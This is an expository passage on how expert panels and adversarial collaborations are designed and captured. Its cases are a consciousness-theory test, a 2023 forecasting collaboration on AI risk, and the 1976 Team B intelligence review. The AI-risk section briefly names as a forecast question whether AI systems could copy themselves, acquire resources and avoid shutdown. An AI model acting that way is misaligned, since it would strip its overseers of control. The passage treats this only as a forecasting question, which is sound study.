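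An appointing authority can reduce this danger by separating the jobs of writing the standard and applying it. It can also test a draft on past cases to see whether it would have caught well-known hazards and cleared products that later proved safe. A draft that would clear asbestos or condemn aspirin at normal doses needs more work. Each side could nominate some of the cases.

### Amending a standard without emptying it

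A standard that nobody can change will eventually force a panel to ignore something important, such as a newly discovered side effect. US drug law offers a compromise for individual trials. A company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design of a trial meant to support approval. Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change only if both sides consent in writing or a senior FDA official finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has come to light since then.

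A panel could use a similar rule. People who had not seen the results would decide on any amendment and publish it with a date and a reason. If the results were already known, the panel would report its conclusion under both the old standard and the new one. Readers could then see whether the amendment had changed the conclusion.

Harmless amendments are common because nobody foresees every case. In a 2023 forecasting project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether AI would cause disasters of a certain size by 2030. In May they added a dated note that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could have happened without them. Six days later they added that falls in a company's market value would not count as damage. Both notes narrowed the question, but readers can see when and why they were added, and nobody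 knew the answer yet.

### How adversarial collaboration works

A registered standard lets one group write the test and everyone else inspect it. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents write the test together. The best-known protocol comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about a puzzle in which people read a description of Linda, who is outspoken and concerned with social justice. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman considered this a basic error of reasoning. Hertwig argued that the error disappears if people instead estimate how many women out of a hundred are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, and that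 some people had misread the word "and". Barbara Mellers served as neutral arbiter.

Under their protocol, the opponents first agree on a study, and each says what result would change their mind at least somewhat. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody misremembers them later. Both sides accept that the first study will probably settle little, and each may propose another. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other withdraws. The parties aim for a single article in which the arbiter describes the results and any agreed conclusions, and each side writes a short discussion of what remains in dispute.

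Under the protocol, a party that has put its prediction in writing cannot easily dismiss the test after losing, and it cannot suppress the result by withdrawing. But the protocol also gives the arbiter a lot of power, so an interested party that chose the arbiter could undo most of these protections.

At the end of their project, Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what their experiments meant, which is normal. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None of the scholars thought the results favored the other side more than their own.

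Most of the scholars nevertheless rated the work above their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. Arguing over the design in advance had exposed choices that each side would otherwise have made without noticing. These responses lean favorable, however, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Isch and colleagues also suspect that people with weak theories avoid such projects. If so, a panel that relied on volunteers might never test the claims that most need testing.

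### A test of two theories of consciousness

The largest recent example concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network towards the back of the brain.

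The Cogitate Consortium, a group committed to neither theory, ran the test under the leadership of a Max Planck Institute in Frankfurt, according to idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025). Dehaene and Tononi both signed the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published in 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. It set out where the theories' predictions differed and how the researchers would interpret each result.

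*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in Nature. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time. The researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

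| What the researchers looked for | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | The prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | Areas at the back; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both regions held some information, but some features hardly appeared in the prefrontal cortex |
| How long activity lasts | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Continuous activity at the back while the image is visible | Continuous activity at the back; almost no prefrontal burst when the image disappeared |
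| Which areas synchronise | Frontal and visual areas | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and visual areas did; areas at the back did not stay synchronised |

Each theory therefore passed some tests and failed one that its supporters considered important. The 2026 paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* explains that the missing burst is hard to blame on poor equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared.

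The consortium did not declare a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a failed prediction counts against a research programme without refuting it, and that scientists should judge a programme by whether it keeps making successful predictions. Workspace supporters then published their own reading of the data. Christof Koch, who favors integrated information theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that neuroscientists would explain consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts that Koch conceded in 2023, but the bet was not about which theory was right.

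The argument also became more bitter after the first results came out in 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiment had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central claims, while the publicity made the theory look like a leading contender. This objection would apply to expert panels too, because a party can agree to a test that it will survive whatever the result, and gain respectability by taking part.

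The two camps have continued to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a long-standing collaborator of Dehaene. The first project took years and did not settle the dispute, but it produced data from tests that both sides helped to design, and it left each side with a failed prediction to explain.

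### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, applied the method to AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

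The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating online and meeting in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. Each person had to summarise the other side's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring.

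Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also agreed about a good deal. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They gave similar odds that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years (40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics). But they disagreed about how quickly such changes could happen. The concerned group's median estimate for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

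The deeper disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Further experiments on AI can't easily settle which starting point is better.

Few near-term events would have brought the groups into agreement. One of the questions that would have done most to narrow their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group gave it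 a 25% chance and would worry slightly less if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that an answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Arithmetic explains part of this. A person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 1% or more. Very confident experts will always say that most tests are unlikely to change their minds, and this is consistent even when they are wrong.

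Apart from one question about economic growth up to 2070, each group's strongest crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have paid most attention to superforecasters, and the concerned group to well-known AI safety researchers. Following people whose judgement one trusts may be sensible, but it also helps a school of thought persist after the evidence has turned against it.

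### The forecasts compared with later events

The participants also estimated how likely AI was to reach certain milestones by 2030. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, would decide whether AI was responsible for a solution. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was able to solve important open problems in mathematics.

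The concerned group gave a 33% chance, and the sceptics 19%, that in 2030 an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions. De Neufville reports that by July 2026 AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Nobody has yet run the contest that the participants defined.

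In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less.

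These results weaken one argument for siding with the sceptics. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* commented that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But superforecasters earned those records mainly on political questions that resolved within a year or so, and they have done worse on AI.

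The same results do not show that the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe was right. Participants had said in 2023 that solving a famous mathematical problem would barely affect their estimates of risk. The concerned group's median would have been 20% if the problem was solved and about 24% if it wasn't, while the sceptics' median would have been 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. Faster progress makes the sceptics' date of 2450 look much too late, but it leaves open whether powerful AI will try to harm people or whether anyone could stop it.

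Estimates of the risk from AI still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% risk of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%.

### When the sides still disagree

A panel that has to approve or reject something even though the experts still disagree can use what their collaboration found. The AI project found one test that mattered to both groups, which was whether a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A regulator could require that test without deciding whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%.

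People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk of disaster was high, and one thought it called for the same response from governments as a 25% risk. If that view is common, a panel could waste months trying to agree on a number when both sides would support the same precautions.

Where the sides also disagree about the decision, the appointing authority needs a rule for unresolved cases and should publish it before the project begins. If a company may sell its product unless both sides agree that it is dangerous, the company benefits from every month of disagreement and has an incentive to nominate the most stubborn scientist it can find. If approval requires agreement that the product is safe, a competitor or campaign group has the same incentive. A deadline helps, as does letting the arbiter report which side failed to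 accept a result it had agreed would count against it.

### Who chooses the two sides

A collaboration between one scientist from each camp can make a lopsided field look evenly divided, as can a panel that gives a small school of thought as many seats as a large one. A company facing strong evidence against its product would welcome that impression. The collaborators should therefore report how many specialists hold each view, as well as which view did better in the test.

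A project that fixes its tests in advance can also leave out most of the field. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* points out that one review lists 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader survey counted more than 200. Cogitate tested only two. Some of its results also bear on rival theories that make the same predictions, but supporters of those theories had not agreed beforehand that the test was fair.

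An adversarial collaboration can include more than two sides. A team led by Bowes (2025) used one to test three hypotheses about the rigidity of political beliefs with 6,181 participants: people on the right are slower to revise their beliefs in response to evidence, people at both extremes are slower, or left and right are equally slow. A panel could also invite anyone to register a prediction before the results come in. This would take very few resources and give overlooked groups a chance to show publicly that they were right.

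In the AI project, the funder, Open Philanthropy, influenced several of these choices. Its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group and recommended background reading for the sceptics. Its researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. For one crux, whether someone had found a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling advanced AI, the concerned group would choose the judges. The reading was sensible, because critics of the earlier tournament thought that superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. The sceptics' estimates changed very little, which suggests that the reading did not sway them. But few people would trust the result if a company funded a similar project on its own product.

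Rosenberg and colleagues used a better arrangement for a question about AI regulation. Any doubtful case would go to experienced forecasters, and each camp would recommend half of them. Each camp could also choose its own representatives this way. An authority that picks both sides can match a strong advocate with a weak one, or find two opponents who already agree on the point that matters most to the authority.

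## The 1976 Team B exercise

An authority can also choose critics from only one side and set them against its own experts. US intelligence did this in 1976, when it let outside critics study its secret files on Soviet nuclear forces and write rival assessments. Three panels of critics, called B Teams, worked under the same rules. Two studied technical questions and improved the official analysis. The third studied Soviet intentions, and its members already thought the official view was too mild. "Team B" now usually refers to this third panel.

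### How the critics got a hearing

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, written for the president and senior officials. In the 1970s the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, issued the estimates. The State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services worked on them with the CIA, and any agency could record a dissent. The estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces came out every year and could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

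The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed this work for the president. Its members included business executives, retired officers and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller. By 1975 the board believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons, according to a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Gerald Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then the director, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation, and the heads of all the agencies backed him. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby.

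An embarrassing internal review made the proposal harder to refuse a second time. Colby had tried to satisfy the board with this review, which examined how well the CIA had judged Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986) quotes a former secretary of the board who said the review was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the proposal. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives.

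In May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a collection of declassified documents, records how Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, explained the change to President Ford. He said the CIA had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that the correction made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces. Critics of the agency drew a more alarming conclusion from the same figures.

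### The ground rules

The board and the CIA had agreed on the rules by June. Anderson's successor, Leo Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, set out twelve points for Bush, which amounted to this procedure:

1. The agencies would prepare that year's estimate as usual. The letter called them the "A Team".
2. Bush would pick three issues for the experiment, in consultation with the national security adviser.
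3. For each issue, Bush would choose a B Team in consultation with a committee of the board. Its members had to be experts who were not working on the estimate.
4. Each B Team would see all the information that the A Team had, and would finish its draft at the same time.
5. The two sides would exchange drafts, defend them face to face, revise them if they wished, and comment in writing on each other's work.
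6. Bush would issue the official estimate. Selected readers would also receive a volume containing the B Teams' reports, the A Team's analysis of the same subjects, and both sides' comments.
7. A panel of senior civilian and military readers would review the experiment.

The letter stated twice that the discussions should not aim at compromise. In several respects these are good rules for a red-team review. The critics could not complain that the agencies had hidden evidence, the agencies had a right of reply, and readers would see the whole argument. The third step was the weak one because it gave the body that had made the complaint a say in choosing the critics and did not require the critics to differ from one another.

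### The two technical panels

One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which mattered because only a very accurate missile can destroy an enemy missile in its underground silo. Another studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) includes minutes of a meeting on 9 September at which members of all three panels discussed their work.

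Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel, thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate indicated. But he said that a missile's accuracy could not be worked out from its design, and that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. A member of the air-defence panel thought Soviet defences could probably cut an attacking bomber force to 10% or 15% of its original size. He and a colleague admitted there was more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

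These panels also tended to see the Soviet Union as more dangerous than the official estimate did, and board members had helped to form them too. Yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between them and the agencies, and judged that both panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. This was most likely because their questions could be checked against measurements. Both sides could argue about the same missile tests and radar sites, and an analyst could point to a measurement when a critic went too far, but no measurement showed whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war.

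The committee praised the way the technical panels worked with the agencies and the usefulness of the panels' criticisms, but it did not examine whether the panels' answers were correct.

### A panel chosen for its opinions

The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the third panel's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. They included Daniel Graham, a general who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary. Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official, also took part.

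Accounts differ on who chose the panel members. The Senate committee found that members of the board took an active role in selecting all three panels. Pipes writes that the CIA, not the board, looked for a leader and approached two other people before Bush settled on him. The agency then gave him a list, mostly of officers and defence scientists, from which he took two names. He proposed the rest himself, and the agency approved seven and turned down two. He had never met anyone on the board. Both accounts could be true if the board influenced the choice of leader, or the list, without dealing with Pipes. In any case, Bush, as the appointing authority, had to approve the members.

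Pipes's panel had closer ties to the board than he suggests. The CIA minutes show that at its first meeting, on 18 August, the panel planned to ask outsiders, possibly including Teller and John Foster, to criticize its draft. Both sat on the board's committee that had pressed for the exercise, so they were unlikely to find the draft too alarming.

At the same meeting, Pipes noted that the board had given the panel no fixed mandate, which he thought was perhaps just as well. The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The panel did not have its complete library of documents until five days later.

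Pipes, who remembers the first meeting as being on 25 August, later denied that his panel had reached its conclusions before it saw the evidence. The minutes do not prove that it had. Graham, at least, knew earlier estimates from his career, and the members then spent weeks with the files. But they had agreed on what was wrong with the estimate before they had the full set of documents.

### What Team B argued

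Team B thought the agencies relied too much on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs, and neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet writings on strategy. Photographs can show how many missiles a country has but not what it wants them for. Team B said analysts filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place.

American strategy at the time rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can destroy it in return. A government that accepts this idea has little reason to build more weapons than it needs for retaliation. Team B argued that Soviet leaders had never accepted it, that they believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they were seeking as much superiority over the United States as they could get. According to Team B, the agencies had missed this partly because they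 examined each new weapon separately and found that none was decisive by itself.

The panel also suspected political influence. It thought analysts had sometimes played down the Soviet build-up in their estimates because of its implications for arms-control talks, but it did not accuse them of following orders.

### Failures of procedure

The Senate committee concluded that the objectives panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. It also found several other faults:

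- Team B spent much of its effort on estimates from earlier years, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.
- The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.
- The exercise cast the agencies as "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views.
- Officials supervised Team B only loosely.
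- Someone leaked secret and one-sided details to the press.

Pipes answers the first of these by saying that the officials he consulted had left the scope of the inquiry to him. He also thought that a single alternative estimate would achieve little if the CIA then went back to its old methods, so the panel had to explain why past estimates had gone wrong. He compared this with the inquiry into the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which examined NASA's management as well as the faulty booster. Robert Galvin, the board member responsible for the exercise, agreed with him in September. This is a reasonable case for a wider inquiry, but Galvin's agreement also supports the committee's complaint about supervision, because only one board member approved the change, informally and after the work had begun.

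A debate between sides of unequal rank tests confidence and status at least as much as evidence. The mismatch mattered most on 5 November, when the two teams met at CIA headquarters. Pipes recalls that some of the agency's analysts were barely out of graduate school. When a member of Team B interrupted the first speaker with a question, the young man sat with his mouth open and said nothing. Howard Stoertz, the senior official in charge of the estimate, had chosen to sit at the back and had to step in.

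The Boston Globe reported on the exercise in October, while the panels were still at work. The New York Times put it on the front page on 26 December, a few weeks before Jimmy Carter became president. Carter had promised to cut defence spending and pursue a new arms treaty with Moscow, so many people saw the story as an attempt to limit his options. The committee could not find out who had leaked the story. Pipes gave the Times reporter a short interview before the article appeared, but says that a senior CIA official had encouraged him to.

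Some members of Team B wanted open publication. On 2 December they discussed how to get their report declassified after the CIA had refused. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit it. Under the ground rules, official readers would get both sides' arguments in one package, but the public got only fragments of one side's.

### Three senators disagree

Three members of the committee added separate views to its report. Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought the report was too mild. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He thought the board's correspondence showed that some of its members cared more about changing the estimates' conclusions than about improving their quality, and had called the estimates deficient because they disagreed with the conclusions.

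Hart also rejected the argument that the exercise had made room for dissent. Every department could already dissent from an estimate, and in 1976 the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought outsiders with known views and a mandate to argue for them had intimidated analysts with more balanced opinions. He saw some value in a worst-case analysis, but believed an estimate should give the director's best judgement of what was likely to happen. He wanted the estimates to stay secret, but he also wanted the director to regularly release enough information for an informed public debate.

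Part of Hart's evidence is weaker than he made it sound. People who think an official conclusion is wrong are the most likely to ask for a review, and their disagreement does not make the request improper. The board then helped choose reviewers who shared its opinion, which is stronger evidence.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought the panel's one-sidedness was reasonable. He saw its purpose as finding out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, which justified picking people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that had alarmed Americans a few years before. Committees tend towards consensus, and a pointed critique forces them to face weaknesses in their arguments. Moynihan predicted that anyone who disliked a review's findings would call the reviewers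 biased. He proposed judging each side by how well it had predicted and explained recent events, and thought the official estimates had largely failed that test.

Moynihan's argument is sound for a panel of critics whose report everyone reads as criticism, but it gives no reason to trust the panel's verdict. If people with these opinions would have found the Soviet threat understated whatever the files contained, readers learn nothing new from that finding. The panel's particular facts and arguments may still be valuable, but readers have to judge them one by one. Moynihan also assumed what was in dispute when he said the purpose was to explain why the estimates had misled. In his letter, Cherne had asked only for possible alternative readings of fragmentary evidence.

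Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge two competing estimates without asking which was closer to the truth. He accused the agencies of a long series of errors in the same direction. They had said that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not go far beyond it, and then that they would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Until shortly before the exercise, officials who disagreed could record their dissent only in small footnotes. Wallop wanted several separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence, rather than more procedures for reaching consensus.

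He was right that a review of a forecast should eventually check whether the forecast came true. But in February 1978 nobody could know how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984, and policymakers had to decide at once how much weight to give each report. People can judge straight away how a panel was chosen and what it was asked.

### Pipes on the Senate's inquiry

Pipes accused the committee of bias in turn. He says its staff assigned the drafting of the report to Harold Ford, who had recently retired from the CIA and later returned to it. He adds that Ford interviewed members of Team B only briefly and relied mainly on John Paisley, the CIA's liaison with the panel. The first draft, finished in May 1977, accused the panel of colluding with the board and leaking to the press. Pipes, Nitze and Graham saw it only after Graham heard of it by chance and Pipes asked for access.

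If this account is accurate, the inquiry began with the same fault it found in Team B, because one side of the dispute wrote the assessment. The committee says it interviewed people from both teams and the board, and rechecked the record after hearing from members of Team B. The published version dropped the personal accusations. Letting the people under criticism read and answer a draft was an easy correction to make, and it seems to have worked.

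The two sides never agreed on how far the exercise changed the official estimate. Pipes says that by December the A Team had adopted his panel's position on every essential point. The committee denied that the estimate had turned around. In a letter to the magazine that had published Pipes's account, Stoertz said that the agencies had grown steadily more worried in the mid-1970s as evidence of Soviet programmes accumulated. He said they had accepted some valid points from the B Teams but not their more extreme views. Pipes replied that a comparison of the drafts would prove him right once the government declassified them.

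### How the forecasts turned out

The Backfire bomber provides the clearest test of Team B's forecasts. The agencies mostly thought that the Soviet Union had built it for targets in Europe and China. Team B argued that it could also reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Just over 20 were in service at the time, but the panel expected the Soviet Union to have built "perhaps 500" by early 1984. The panel thought that so many Backfires, together with large numbers of a smaller new bomber, would be more than Europe and China required, which suggested that some had another purpose.

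Anne Hessing Cahn, who later wrote a critical history of the exercise, put the number of Backfire bombers in 1984 at 235. Team B's forecast implied that the factory would build nearly 70 a year, but the actual average was about 30. This error also weakens the panel's argument about Soviet intentions, because the panel had inferred the bomber's purpose partly from the number it expected. The panel did report contrary evidence, including the shortage of tanker aircraft and the rarity of refuelling exercises.

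Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The agencies had concluded that the Soviet navy had little chance of learning to track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B knew of a large Soviet research effort on ways to detect submarines without sound, and found it hard to understand why no working system had appeared. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, treating the lack of evidence as a reason to suspect a hidden success. As far as is publicly known, the Soviet navy did not gain the ability to track the American missile fleet in those ten years, so the agencies' forecast held up. Team B gave better practical advice when it asked for a thorough review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome", though its own members did not meet that standard.

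On civil defence, the panel saw no reason the Soviet Union could not reach its goal of keeping deaths in a nuclear war below 10 million. It based this partly on a 1969 Soviet manual, though it also cited American air force studies that described the goal as feasible. It put Soviet spending on civil defence at about a billion dollars a year, or roughly four dollars a person. No war has tested the claim, but a government manual is poor evidence of how many people would survive. The panel also thought it difficult to overestimate the scale of Soviet work on lasers and particle beams as defences against missiles. The Soviet Union never deployed either for that purpose.

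Team B took the CIA's doubled estimate of Soviet defence spending as proof that the civilian economy placed no limit on Soviet nuclear forces. Rumsfeld had concluded from the same figure that Soviet factories were inefficient. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, notes that Soviet military production and the wider economy began to stagnate in the mid-1970s. CIA economists similarly concluded in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

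Most broadly, the panel warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 but did not directly challenge the Western alliance. Team B had also said that much would depend on how the West responded, so its supporters can credit the American build-up of the 1980s with preventing such a challenge, though this is hard to test.

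### Where the official estimates had erred

Team B's case was stronger on past estimates, which its annex traces from 1962 to 1975. In 1964 the agencies did not believe that the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in long-range missiles and bombers. Air Force intelligence warned in a footnote in 1966 that Moscow was determined to end its inferiority. The number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers tripled in the two years to 1967, and by 1968 the agencies expected the Soviets to overtake the American total shortly. In 1964 the agencies had also forecast that the Soviet fleet of medium-range bombers and tankers would shrink from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 in 1976.

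The agencies' errors ran in both directions. Team B noted in its own report that in the 1960s the agencies tended to expect new medium-range missiles too early, and that one missile never appeared in the numbers they forecast. At the meeting on 9 September, a participant whose name the CIA has deleted from the minutes argued that periods of underestimation followed periods of overestimation. That pattern fits the record better than Team B's claim that the agencies had consistently understated the threat.

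The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) is a draft internal review by staff who served the whole intelligence community and had reread the estimates issued since 1960. They complained that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view, but they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Soviet planners had considered a strategy of assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, and American analysts had missed the change because they paid too little attention to Soviet military writing.

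The staff also found that analysis supported only about half of the estimates' comparisons of American and Soviet strength. They rejected the suggestion of political bias and blamed the errors of the 1960s on short-sighted study of the missile programmes then under way. Because they worked for the agencies under attack, they had a motive to dismiss the report, so their concessions are stronger evidence than their denials.

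The agencies later made the opposite mistake. A 1989 CIA evaluation found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. These errors began before Team B met, so the panel cannot have been their only cause. But it pressed for more pessimistic estimates when the existing ones already overstated the pace of modernisation.

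The argument about Soviet intentions has never ended. Stoertz thought that Soviet behaviour after 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's belief that Moscow expected to be able to win a nuclear war. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had toned down their boasts about winning largely because of the publicity about Team B, so by his reasoning both the boasts and their disappearance supported his view. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, reprinted parts of the report with approval in 2025 and warned that analysts still make the mistakes it described. The reprint leaves out the panel's statement that its members had been picked for their sombre views.

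### Whether the exercise was captured

The table applies the seven points of entry to the panel on Soviet objectives.

| Entry point | What happened in 1976 | Sign of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | The rules admitted experts from inside or outside government, whatever their views | No |
| Selection | Bush approved a panel with one outlook, and the board had a hand in the choice | Yes |
| Charge | The panel asked whether Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimate said; no panel had to ask whether they were less so | Yes |
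| Evidence | The rules gave both sides the same secret files, though Team B had only twelve weeks to read them | No |
| Voting rule | The panel redrafted its report until its members agreed, and Bush kept control of the official estimate | No |
| Payment | Neither the committee nor the three senators raised it as a problem | None known |
| Publication | Official readers would get both sides together; newspapers printed one-sided fragments | Possibly, since nobody traced the leaks |

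"Captured" is too strong a word for the official estimate, because the agencies kept their own analysts and their right to dissent, and the evidence that they simply gave in comes mainly from Pipes. Team B is better described as an advocate that the government appointed for one side only than as a captured panel, because capture has to last and the panel existed for only a few months. It also stated its members' leanings on the first page of its report. The harm came from readers who mistook its brief for an independent second opinion. The report's secrecy made that mistake easier, since the public could not read the statement of the members' leanings.

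Team B's ideas did gain lasting influence, but mostly through electoral politics. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that campaigned for higher defence spending, and Pipes joined its leadership. Pipes reports that nearly thirty of Ronald Reagan's early appointees in 1981 belonged to the committee. They took office because Reagan had won an election, which is how a democracy is supposed to settle arguments about defence policy.

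The official side had a similar weakness. The committee found that senior readers' preferences had kept the estimate focused on weapons, with too little about Soviet aims to be useful. Pipes says that Richard Nixon's White House had encouraged this because pessimistic views of Soviet intentions hindered better relations with Moscow. If so, policymakers had influenced what the official estimate was asked to cover before the board tried to influence its conclusions.

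### Which repairs would have helped

The committee's most useful recommendation is that policymakers should define the questions without influencing the answers. Under a neutral charge, Team B would have considered whether the evidence supported a more or less threatening view of Soviet aims than the official one. Its members might still have reached a grim conclusion, but they would have had to address the evidence against it.

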